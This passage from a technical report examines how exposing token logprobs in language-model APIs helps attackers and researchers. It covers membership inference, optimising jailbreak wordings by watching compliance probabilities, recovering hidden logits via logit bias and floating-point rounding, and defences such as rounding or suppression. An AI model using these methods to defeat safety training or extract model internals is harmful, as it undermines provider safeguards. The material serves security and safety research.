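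Better training was a more effective defense than coarser output. A penalty on large weights reduced the attack's accuracy on the shopping records from 92% to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%.

Researchers later developed attacks that use only labels, at first against classifiers, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). He, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to language models in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They show the model the beginning of a text, see which token it writes next, and measure how close that token is in meaning to the actual next token. For example, if the text is "We all love" and the model writes "like" after "We all", it probably gave "love" a higher probability than if it had written "hate". They estimate the text's perplexity from these similarities.

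### Can anyone tell what a large language model trained on?

Large language models are harder targets than those classifiers because they are usually trained on each text only once or a few times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters to test how well an attacker with extensive resources could do. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text (its average logprob with the sign reversed) with the losses of 128 other models, some of which were trained on that text.

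Even so, the AUROC never reached 0.7 when models trained on each text once, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. When a small model trained twice on half the data, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Companies that fine-tune a model by repeating a small set of private documents may therefore face a greater risk than the single-pass figures suggest. The attack's success also didn't correlate with how easily the model could be made to reproduce a text, so a weak membership attack doesn't rule out extraction. Formal measures of that risk fall under differential privacy.

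Some text-only attacks reportedly work much better, on much larger models. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate each word's probability by sampling the next word repeatedly. They also measure how the estimates change when they first insert other texts known to be inside or outside the training data. Their AUROC was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

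These scores probably reflect the dates of the events more than whether the articles were in the training data. The test set comes from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026), which used Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from March to September 2025 as non-members. The older events would be more familiar to a model even if it had never been trained on those particular articles. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) and *CheckMIABench* (2026) both warn that splitting a test by date can produce high scores this way.

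One of Niu and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. On an older test that is also split by date, their estimate of a text's probability had an AUROC of 0.59 by itself. The AUROC rose to 0.85 when they added the comparison texts, which came from the same two periods as the texts they were testing.

Logprobs seem to make attacks only a little more accurate at detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Yi and Li compared attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model using text from seven sources. A simple attack based on logprobs had an average AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.703 for their text-only attack. The training texts and the other texts may differ in ways besides membership, but Yi and Li tested both attacks on the same texts.

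Logprobs make a much larger difference to the number of requests needed. With logprobs for supplied text, a user can score a passage in one request. Niu and colleagues instead took ten samples per word in each of three contexts, or about 960 requests for a 32-word passage. Top-20 access falls in between. A user could submit the passage one word at a time and look for the real next word among the 20 alternatives, but the list would often omit the rare words that several attacks rely on most.

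### What withholding logprobs protects

Logprobs help most with recovering a hidden prompt's exact wording, and the strongest method needs them for thousands of tokens that the attacker chooses. A provider can block that method and still return logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens. But a system prompt is still not a safe place for secrets, because the model's text output alone can reveal the prompt's meaning and sometimes its wording.

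Membership inference is still possible without logprobs, but it is harder. With or without them, the evidence that it works well on large models is weak. The PIN attack needs only text from the API, so developers should follow Bhardwaj and colleagues' advice and keep credentials out of any context that produces visible random output.

Logprobs for text the user supplies are riskier than a top-20 list because they would help with all three attacks. An attacker can use them to score a suspected training text directly and to test candidate secrets without the weights. If the API puts a hidden prompt before the user's text, the attacker can also get the probability of any token by appending it, then use those probabilities for inversion. Researchers need this same access to measure perplexity, so a provider could offer it to them on a separate endpoint with no hidden prompt or customer data in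 the context. That would protect the hidden prompt, but it would not prevent membership inference or stop an attacker from testing secrets that leaked through another service running the same model.

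## How probabilities help attacks on safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it usually leaves a small chance that the model will comply. A model might refuse a particular request 99% of the time and comply the other 1%. Someone trying to raise that 1% can experiment with different wordings, and token probabilities would show whether each change helped, even while the model was still refusing. Withholding the probabilities makes this search much slower, but it also prevents safety researchers from using them to measure how close a model is to failing.

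### Graded and yes/no feedback

Suppose a model complies with one wording of a harmful request 1% of the time and with another 5% of the time. Someone who tries each wording once will probably get two refusals and learn almost nothing, because an answer only shows whether the model complied, while token probabilities can show how likely it was to comply. If the first token shows whether the model is refusing, the logprob of complying is −4.6 for the first wording and −3.0 for the second, so one query each is enough to see which is closer to working. Without logprobs, an attacker would need about 140 answers to each wording to tell them apart at two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

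Small improvements to an attack's wording are far harder to detect from whether the model complies or refuses than from logprobs. Raising the compliance rate from 1% to about 1.05% raises the logprob by 0.05. Exact logprobs show this change immediately, while detecting it by counting refusals takes over 300,000 answers to each wording.

The first token is only part of the signal, because a model can word a refusal in many ways or begin to comply and then stop. But the signal appears early. Park and colleagues, who had full logits, found that the first five tokens predicted jailbreak success with an AUROC of 0.77.

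### What yes/no feedback cost attackers of image classifiers

Researchers first measured how much graded feedback helps attackers on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing an image's pixels. Score-based attacks use the classifier's probabilities, while decision-based attacks use only the label it chooses. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tried to make a classifier of everyday photographs give a wrong label they had picked in advance.

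| What the classifier returned | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| all probabilities | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| the top label and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| the top label only | 2.7 million | 90% |

Hiding all the probabilities except one meant the attack needed about 4 times as many queries, and hiding the last one multiplied that number by another 54. If language models behave similarly, a provider gains little by shortening the list of logprobs and much more by removing it. The attack was still affordable with labels only. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for one commercial image service, it would have cost about $6,500, compared with $28 with all the probabilities.

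Later estimates of the gap vary widely. *BO-DBA* (2021) reported that decision-based attacks take tens of thousands to millions of queries, while the best score-based ones take under a thousand. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) gave figures of thousands for decision-based attacks and dozens for score-based ones. The attack in *RayS* (2020) used only labels and succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average of 574 queries, but it counted any wrong label as a success, which is a much easier goal than the one Ilyas and colleagues set.

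*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 29 attacks and finds that both kinds have become more efficient over the years. Score-based attacks still typically need fewer queries and succeed more often, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026).

These ratios don't transfer directly to language models. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to swap whole words, and a refusal can span many tokens. The image results show that graded feedback can reduce an attacker's work by a factor of hundreds, but they don't measure the reduction for attacks on chatbots.

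### What rounding and noise do to the signal

Rounding hides most improvements smaller than its step. If an API rounds logprobs to one decimal place, an increase from −4.605 to −4.555 is invisible because both values round to −4.6. A small improvement shows only if it crosses a rounding boundary, but several small ones together will eventually cross one.

Rounding the probability instead of the logprob hides more from an attacker when the model is unlikely to comply. At two decimal places, a compliance probability below 0.5% is reported as zero, and one that starts at 1% is reported as 0.01 until it reaches 1.5%. This gives little protection once the model is more likely to comply, because the attacker can see a rise from 30% to 31%.

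Independent noise hides an improvement only until the attacker has averaged enough answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the improvement is Δ, the number of queries per wording needed to detect it at two standard errors is

n = 2 × (2σ / Δ)²

With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, this is 2 × 20² = 800 queries per wording. An attacker who can tolerate some wrong choices needs fewer. With 200 queries per wording, the attacker would pick the better of two wordings 84% of the time, but with one query each, this would fall to 53%.

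Repeatable noise adds the same error each time a request is sent, so an attacker can't reduce the error by resending the request. Each wording has its own fixed error, and the difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A logprob improvement of 0.05 is too small to detect against that noise, but an increase in compliance from 1% to 20% raises the logprob by 3.0, which is more than four times the standard deviation.

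The table shows roughly how many queries per wording it takes to detect a small and a large improvement.

| What the API returns | From 1% to 1.05% | From 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| exact logprobs | 1 | 1 |
| logprobs rounded to one decimal place | often hidden, however many queries | 1 |
| logprobs with independent noise (σ = 0.5) | 800 | 1 |
| logprobs with repeatable noise (σ = 0.5) | hidden, however many repeats | 1 |
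| text only | over 300,000 | about 20 |

The last row limits what any of these protections can achieve, because an attacker can always ignore the logprobs and count refusals.

Some defenses for image classifiers deliberately distort the scores so that changes that help an attack appear to weaken it. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* proposed one such defense. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found that a classifier with this defense was 61.7% accurate under an ordinary attack but only 41.5% accurate when the attacker allowed for the distortion. Their own defense adds jumps to the scores so that the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped. The distortion is limited in size, so large improvements should still be visible, and it has no effect on attackers who use only labels.

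Javeri and colleagues also give attackers misleading scores, and report no loss of accuracy on normal images. But accuracy depends only on the top label, which their method never changes. If a language model provider did the same, a developer who uses logprobs to decide which answers to trust would get deliberately wrong numbers.

### Withholding probabilities only on sensitive requests

A provider could return logprobs for ordinary requests and withhold them when a request looks sensitive. Most users would be unaffected, but missing logprobs would reveal which requests the provider had judged sensitive. Census offices have the same problem when they hide small counts. Suppose an office blanked every count of 1 or 2 in the earlier village table. A blank in the cell for doctors with a disability would show that the count wasn't zero, and since the village has only one doctor, it would reveal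 that this doctor has a disability.

Databases that refuse risky queries can leak in this way too. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the database refuses because the answer would reveal someone's value. If the largest were 9, for example, the user couldn't tell whose number it was. The answer would reveal a value only if the largest were 5, because all three numbers would then have to be 5. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from the refusal.

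Withholding logprobs for only some requests could cause a serious leak in a model API. Suppose a provider withheld them whenever the model was more likely to refuse than to comply. An attacker comparing two wordings of a request could then distinguish a compliance rate of 49% from one of 51% with a single query for each wording, whereas counting refusals would take about 5,000 answers to each. The rule would hide the probabilities but give the attacker a yes/no signal much more precise than the refusals themselves. A separate classifier that judged only the topic of the request would reveal less about the model, but it would let attackers learn which wordings the classifier missed.

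*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) addresses this problem with simulatable auditing. The database decides whether to refuse a query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers. The user already has all of this information and could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

A provider could follow the same principle by making logprobs depend on the type of account, or by withholding them whenever the returned text is plainly a refusal. Withholding them on refusals tells the user nothing new, because the refusal is already visible. Attackers would lose the graded signal while the model is still refusing, when it is most useful to them, and a developer classifying complaints would be unaffected. The rule would be hard to apply to very short outputs, because one token may not show whether the model is refusing.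 It would also remove logprobs from the answers that refusal researchers most want to measure.

### Attackers who have only text

Some attacks use only text, and sometimes repeating a request is enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any special wording. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

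Attackers can also get graded feedback from a different model. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the best image attacks of both kinds used a substitute model to guide the search, so they needed fewer queries to the target. Anyone can read the full logits of an open-weight language model, and no API restriction can prevent that. How well this guidance transfers to a particular closed model is a separate question.

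Slowing attackers down is still useful if the provider is watching for them. Attacks on image classifiers typically send thousands of nearly identical queries, and *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that detected one kind of label-only attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. An attacker who has to repeat a harmful request 800 times is also easier to notice than one who needs a single query.

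But attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, as the companies distilling Claude did. Some honest users also repeat requests, for example to measure how often a model gives the same answer. The extra queries therefore help the provider most when it can link accounts and judge what the requests are for.

### How safety researchers use the same signal

A test that a model passes 1,000 times can still hide a failure that will occur once in 100,000 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used probabilities to predict such failures before they happened. For each test query, they measured p, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest p grew as they tested more queries, and extended the trend with the formula

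−ln(−ln p) = a + b ln n

where n is the number of queries, and a and b come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 0.001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 0.01. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more reductions of a third give p = 0.05 for 10,000 queries and 0.13 for 100,000. Yes/no results would be of little use here, because the model would probably have refused even the riskiest query in the test.

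Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the test, since only ten of them determine the trend.

Angell and colleagues instead estimate how often a model fails on one particular request. They sample answers from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often, and then correct for the alteration:

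estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original and altered models. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The study also found that innocent rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a model that looks safe with one wording may not be safe with another.

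Other researchers use the signal to compare languages or to reduce needless refusals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several standard refusal phrases. For comparisons between languages, it also divides each phrase's logprob by its number of tokens, because longer phrases tend to have lower probabilities. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the logprob of a helpful answer from the logprob of a refusal to see whether new training has made a model less likely to refuse harmless requests.

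Providers can make all these measurements on their own models, whatever their APIs return. Outside researchers studying closed models mostly can't, even with top-20 access, because the measurements need logprobs for answers the researcher chooses. They have to count failures in the model's text instead.

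## Releasing fewer tokens and fewer digits

A provider can reveal less by leaving some tokens out of its answers (suppression) or by reporting probabilities more coarsely (rounding). Both methods suit a table that an agency publishes once. They work much less well on a model API that offers logit bias, because it lets users shift a hidden number by an amount they know.

### Why agencies hide more than the sensitive cell

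*Statistical Disclosure Control*, a US Census Bureau paper, gives an example with oil refineries at three sites. This table shows their output in millions of gallons:

| Site | Gasoline | Kerosene | Paraffin | Diesel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 800 | 900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 700 | 550 | 700 | 800 | 2,750 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,750 | 1,900 | 1,800 | 7,250 |

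Site 2 has only one paraffin refinery, so the 300 in its row is that refinery's output. Blanking that cell alone doesn't hide the number, because the row total still gives 1,800 − 500 − 400 − 600 = 300. Blanking kerosene at Site 2 as well prevents that subtraction, but the paraffin column still gives 1,900 − 900 − 700 = 300. If the agency keeps all the totals, it has to blank at least four cells, such as kerosene and paraffin at both Site 1 and Site 2. Statistics Netherlands' *A general formulation of the secondary cell suppression problem* (2010) calls hiding the sensitive cell primary suppression and hiding the others secondary suppression.

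The agency could hide totals instead, but readers often want these most. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook, advises agencies to avoid suppressing totals as far as possible.

Even with four cells blank, readers can narrow down the hidden values. If x is the hidden 300, the totals mean the other three cells must be 700 − x, 1,200 − x and 500 + x. Since output can't be negative, x must be between 0 and 700. Agencies can find such ranges with linear programming, which computes the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. De Waal and Coutinho (2020), in *Solving the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression*, use it for this kind of check. If a range is too narrow, the agency hides more cells. *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints* uses integer programming to choose them so that the table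 loses as little information as possible.

A top-K list looks safer than the refinery table because it reveals only the sum of all its hidden probabilities. In the running example, the 997 hidden tokens add up to 0.03, so the probability of Unsure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03.

Logit bias removes this protection if the API applies it before reporting logprobs. Each new bias then produces a new list computed from the same hidden numbers. A user could raise two hidden tokens into the list with each query, compare both with Yes, and expose all 997 in 499 queries.

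Showing only the top token would not have solved the problem. Carlini and colleagues found a way to measure a token that never appears in the list. The user lowers the hidden token's logit by 1 and watches the top token, which becomes slightly more probable because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. If the top token's logprob is y before the change and y′ after it, the hidden token's probability is

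p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

Lowering Unsure's logit by 1 raises the logprob of Yes from −0.4780 to −0.4717, and the formula then gives Unsure a probability of 0.01. But the method depends heavily on the last digits of the logprob. Lowering the logit of one of the 996 obscure tokens by 1 would raise the logprob of Yes by only 0.000013.

A provider can't check every possible bias in advance, so it is better to calculate the reported logprobs before applying the bias, as OpenAI now does. Every request with the same prompt then returns the same list.

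### What a top-K list leaves open

For a user who can't steer the list, Nie and colleagues proved how much one answer leaves undetermined. They consider every distribution that fits the answer and find the largest total variation distance between any two of them. If the API shows only relative scores, this distance is

U = M·exp(τ) / (Z + M·exp(τ))

Here M is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest visible score, and Z is the sum of exp(score) over the visible tokens.

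In the running example, relative scores would show that the probabilities of Yes, No and Maybe are in the ratio 62 to 31 to 4, but not how much probability the hidden tokens have. A hidden token could have any score up to Maybe's. If they all had almost no probability, Yes would have 0.64. If all 997 were as probable as Maybe, Yes would have only 0.015. With 0.62, 0.31 and 0.04 as the exponentiated scores, the formula gives

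U = (997 × 0.04) / (0.97 + 997 × 0.04) = 39.88 / 40.85 ≈ 0.976

The user therefore knows very little for certain about the full distribution. If the API returns ordinary logprobs, the user knows much more, because these also fix the hidden tail mass at 0.03. Any two distributions consistent with the logprobs then agree on Yes, No and Maybe, and can differ only in how they divide the 0.03 among the hidden tokens. They are furthest apart when, for example, one gives all of it to Unsure and the other gives all of it to another hidden token, which makes the distance between them 0.03. In general, the largest distance equals the hidden tail mass, as long as there are enough hidden tokens for the two distributions to place that mass on entirely different ones.

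Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on their math model at 3,200 text positions. With the top 20 tokens, the distance averaged 0.908 for relative scores and 0.176 for ordinary logprobs. Increasing the number of relative scores from five to 100 lowered the average only from 0.984 to 0.809.

These are worst cases. A distance of 0.908 allows for all of the model's 151,916 hidden tokens being as likely as the 20th, which no useful language model would produce. An outsider who knows something about the model can reduce the distance. If the outsider has the open model that the provider fine-tuned, and assumes that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the average distance falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But that assumption was wrong for this model, because fine-tuning had changed its logits much more. Even a limit of 5 was exceeded at 21% of positions.

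The researchers also calculated how accurately anyone could estimate the hidden probabilities. With the top 20 relative scores, no method can guarantee a KL divergence below about 0.54 from the true distribution. To guarantee a KL divergence of 0.1, the distance would have to be about 0.25 or less, far below what they measured even with 100 tokens.

A provider could return only relative scores by rescaling the visible probabilities to add up to 1. In the running example, Yes, No and Maybe would become 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. This would hide the tail mass from anyone who looked at a single answer, but about 3% of sampled answers would begin with a hidden token, and 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate the tail mass to within about 0.01. Developers who use the probabilities to spot wrong answers would lose a useful warning that the model gave some probability to tokens outside the list. For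 most providers, the small gain in secrecy isn't worth that loss.

The theorem also assumes that what a user learns from one prompt doesn't help them infer anything about the hidden tokens after another, but the last layer links them all. In the five-token toy model, two visible logits were enough to find the other three once the outsider knew two full columns. A large model is better protected because 20 logprobs provide only 19 differences, while a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 4,096 differences. The theorem also doesn't cover a user who builds up text one token at a time. Its limits apply to recovering a distribution, and distillers can still copy the model's abilities from text.

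### The price of a hidden logit

Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries it takes to recover logits through increasingly restricted interfaces. All of these interfaces accept a logit bias.

| Visible logprobs | Method | Queries per logit | Precision in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 5 | compare four tokens with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| top 5 | solve for five tokens at once | 0.64 | 11.5 |
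| top 1 | lower a hidden token and watch the top one | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| none | search for one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| none | search for many tokens together | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| none | the same, with better-chosen biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing the logprobs made the best attack take about 15 times as many queries. To find a hidden dimension of 4,096, an attacker would need the logits of about 4,100 tokens for each of about 4,100 prompts. Collecting them would take about 4 million queries if the API returned five logprobs and about 62 million if it returned none.

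When an API returns no logprobs, the simplest method is the binary search Morris and colleagues used to find the smallest logit bias that makes a token the most likely one. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1.

The better methods add biases to as many as 300 tokens at once, the limit OpenAI set at the time. If the model writes token k, that token's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so one answer gives about 300 comparisons. Combining the comparisons from many answers narrows the range of possible values for each logit. The fastest method chooses biases that give each token a roughly equal chance of being written, because an answer is most informative when the attacker can't predict it.

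Information theory limits how far such methods can improve. An answer that names one of N tokens carries at most log₂N bits, which is 8.2 bits for 300 tokens. If a logit lies somewhere in a range of width B, finding it to within ε takes log₂(B/ε) bits, so

queries per logit ≥ log₂(B/ε) / log₂N

With B = 100, the bound ranges from 1.53 to 3.57 queries per logit for 6 to 23 bits of precision. At 18 bits, it is about 3.0, and the fastest method takes 3.7, so there is little room for improvement under the bound's assumptions. The bound assumes that logits are independent and spread evenly across the range, but Carlini and colleagues expect real logits to cluster, which a better attack could exploit. An attacker who had already worked out the last layer could also calculate most of the logits instead of measuring them.

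Removing logprobs protects the hidden logits less than it seems to. Under the bound, if the user can choose 300 biases, each word of text can still reveal up to 8 bits about the logits. Without logit bias, repeating a question at temperature 0 gives the same word and normally reveals nothing new. Removing logit bias therefore protects the logits more than removing logprobs does, but it also prevents users from banning words or restricting the model to a list of labels.

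### A leak through floating-point arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, all these methods recover the logits only up to a shared constant, which should remain hidden. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that a user can recover the constant anyway, because computers round the result when they add a bias to a logit.

Computers usually store such numbers in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. The gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above. Chen and Gong's example compares a model whose top two logits are 30 and 28 with one whose logits are 29.875 and 27.875. Both models give identical probabilities. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4, about 4.0000014, to the second's:

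| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| First token after the bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, exact sum | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Second token as stored | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Result | a tie | the second token wins |

If the software breaks ties in favor of the first token, the two models write different words, so the user can tell them apart. With a series of such queries near a power of two, the user can find the exact value of a logit, which determines the constant. Chen and Gong proved that 52 queries are enough for the 32-bit format if the user already knows roughly where the logits lie.

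The search takes longer when the user doesn't start with a single known range. The researchers recovered the logits for all 128 test prompts on each of three popular programs for running language models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), using an average of about 119 requests per prompt. They ran the servers themselves and kept the conditions fixed. In another test, changing how many requests the computer processed together changed the recovered logits for 15 of 16 prompts. A busy commercial service would be a harder target because the logits could change during the search.

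The constant has little value by itself, but it is needed to recover the last layer completely. On a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens, Chen and Gong recovered the whole layer up to the usual linear transformation. Without the constants, they would have missed a component that all the rows share. Finding the constants took less than 2% of the roughly 14,300 answers they needed per prompt.

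Providers can fix this leak without hiding anything from users. Software normally subtracts the highest logit from every logit just before computing probabilities, to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. Chen and Gong recommend doing this before adding the bias instead. Two models whose logits differ only by a constant then have the same logits when the bias is added. In their tests, the change removed all 2,578 cases in which a query had distinguished such models. It didn't alter the model's choice of word under any of 9,216 random biases, although it did change the choice in some near-ties that they had deliberately set up.

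### Rounding probabilities or logprobs

Rounding is simpler than choosing which tokens to hide, but a provider has to decide what to round. Steps of equal size in probability are very different from steps of equal size in logprob:

| Token | Probability | Known range if probability is rounded to 0.01 | Known range if logprob is rounded to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.62 | 0.615 to 0.625 | 0.577 to 0.638 |
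| No | 0.31 | 0.305 to 0.315 | 0.287 to 0.317 |
| Maybe | 0.04 | 0.035 to 0.045 | 0.039 to 0.043 |
| Unsure | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.0096 to 0.0106 |
| One obscure token | 0.00002 | 0 to 0.005 | 0.000019 to 0.000021 |

A logprob step of 0.1 corresponds to about a tenth of the token's probability, so rounding the logprob and rounding the probability are equally precise when the probability is about 0.1. Rounding the probability preserves more detail for tokens above that value, while rounding the logprob preserves more for tokens below it.

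Rounding the probability hides more about unlikely tokens, which attackers need to compare when they try to recover the last layer or identify a hidden prompt. Classifiers and graded scores would work nearly as well as before, but perplexity would often become infinite.

For users who need to distinguish probabilities close to 1 to spot wrong answers, a provider could report extra digits for the top token only. This would reveal the combined probability of all the other tokens, but not how it is divided among them. An attacker could also see how close a refusal was to certain, so the extra digits would be safest on answers that are not refusals.

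### Fixed and random rounding

An agency that rounds to the nearest multiple of 5 always publishes a count of 11 as 10. With random rounding, it publishes 10 with probability 4/5 and 15 with probability 1/5, so the average is still 11.

Random rounding can hide more than rounding to the nearest multiple because a reader can't tell which way each number moved. Suppose an agency rounds to the nearest 5 and publishes two counts as 0 and 0, with a total of 5. Each count is at most 2 and the total is at least 3, so the true counts must be 1 and 2, in either order, or both 2. Under random rounding, a published 0 could be anything from 0 to 4 and a published 5 anything from 1 to 9, so many more pairs of counts are possible.

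The advantage disappears if the user can repeat the query and the API makes a fresh random choice each time. Random rounding to one decimal place would turn No's logprob of −1.171 into −1.2 in 71% of answers and −1.1 in the rest, and the average of 100 answers would usually be within 0.01 of the true value. Fixed rounding gives −1.2 every time, so repeating the query reveals nothing more. A provider that used random rounding would need to make the same choice whenever it received the same query.

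Random rounding has one benefit for honest users who add up many logprobs. If each of 1,000 tokens has a logprob of −0.04, fixed rounding to one decimal place reports 0 for all of them, so the total is 0 instead of −40. Random rounding would report −0.1 for about 400 of the tokens, so the total would be about right. But a second decimal place would solve the problem here without randomness, so most APIs have little reason to copy this part of the agencies' practice.

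### How rounding affected earlier model theft

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested rounding as a defense against attacks on simpler models. One was logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. The probability reveals the sum exactly, so each query gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them all. The researchers copied their two-class models with an average of 41 queries.

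They then rounded the outputs of models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the predicted labels. At the time, the machine learning service BigML reported five decimal places and Amazon reported 16 significant digits, so their rounding offered no protection.

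Two decimal places still reveal so much because the rounding error can be fairly small. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.62 corresponds to a sum of 0.490. If the attacker knows only that the probability is between 0.615 and 0.625, the sum is between 0.468 and 0.511. The attacker can reduce the effect of this error by using more equations than there are unknowns, and can avoid inputs for which the probability rounds to 0 or 1, where the error would be much larger.

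Rounding better protected decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. The attack used the reported confidence to tell which leaf an input had reached, then changed the input to see which questions led there. Rounding to three decimal places makes two leaves with confidences of 0.8731 and 0.8734 indistinguishable. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack. For two others, it had no effect until the researchers rounded to two places. Rounding the confidence never affected the attack on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because every leaf gave a different predicted number.

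| Target | Effect of rounding |
|---|---|
| Models with a softmax output | none at 4–5 decimal places, weaker attack at 2–3 |
| Most classification trees | severe damage to the attack at 3–4 decimal places |
| Regression trees | none from rounding confidence |

A language model's last layer is more like logistic regression than a decision tree, so modest rounding would probably slow its recovery without stopping it. The layer is a harder target than logistic regression because it has millions of weights and the attacker can control the hidden vectors only indirectly, through prompts. Rounding probabilities to 0.01 would also reduce nearly all of them to zero, and zeros can't be converted back into logits.

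Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on Llama 7B with its weights stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and it found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries. This doesn't show how well rounding an API's answers would work, because they rounded the model's weights, not its answers. A table of coarser weights still has the same number of columns, so the logits still have the same low rank. Rounding the answers would add a small error to every logit, so the logits would no longer have exactly that rank.

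### Reading below the rounding step

A user who can shift a rounded number by a known amount can recover the missing digits. The logprob of No, −1.171, rounds to −1.2. Suppose the API applies logit bias before rounding and accepts fractional values. The user can then find the true logprob as follows:

1. Add a small bias to No and check whether the API still reports −1.2.
2. Raise or lower the bias until the report changes from −1.2 to −1.1. This happens at a bias of about 0.031.
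3. At that point, the shifted logprob must be −1.15, the boundary between the two values. This corresponds to a probability of 0.3166.
4. Undo the bias by dividing the odds by exp(0.031). The result is the original probability, 0.31.

Each query halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten queries add about three decimal places. Coarser rounding would barely slow the user down, since doubling the rounding step requires only one more query. The attacks without logprobs use the same principle. Returning only the top token is the coarsest possible rounding, but a user who can set logit bias can still recover 18 bits of each logit.

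Temperature can serve the same purpose if the API applies it before reporting logprobs. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap between the logprobs of Yes and No grows from 0.693 to 6.93. Rounding both logprobs to one decimal place can change this gap by at most 0.1. When the user divides by 10 to recover the original gap, the error is at most 0.01.

Rewording the prompt also changes the logprobs, but by an amount the user doesn't know, so the rounded logprobs for the new prompt reveal little about the missing digits of the old ones. Rounding therefore protects much more if the provider calculates logprobs from the original logits, ignoring the user's bias and temperature, and then rounds them.

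Rounded logprobs may still leak some detail because processing requests in batches makes the values fluctuate slightly. If a logprob sometimes appears as −1.1 and sometimes as −1.2, its true value is probably close to −1.15. This reveals extra detail only for values near a rounding boundary, so most tokens would be unaffected.

### What the spare digits reveal

Logprobs with many digits can also reveal how a provider's computers store numbers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the numerical format of a model's logits from a single API response (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, ICLR 2026).

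Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 2 and 4, for example, it can store only multiples of 1/64. The software later subtracts a shared constant from every logit to get the logprobs, using a more precise 32-bit format, so the results look like ordinary long decimals. In one example, two logprobs are −1.012399 and −2.371774. Subtracting the second from the first removes the constant and leaves 1.359375, which is exactly 87/64. Logits stored with 32 bits would rarely give such a simple fraction.

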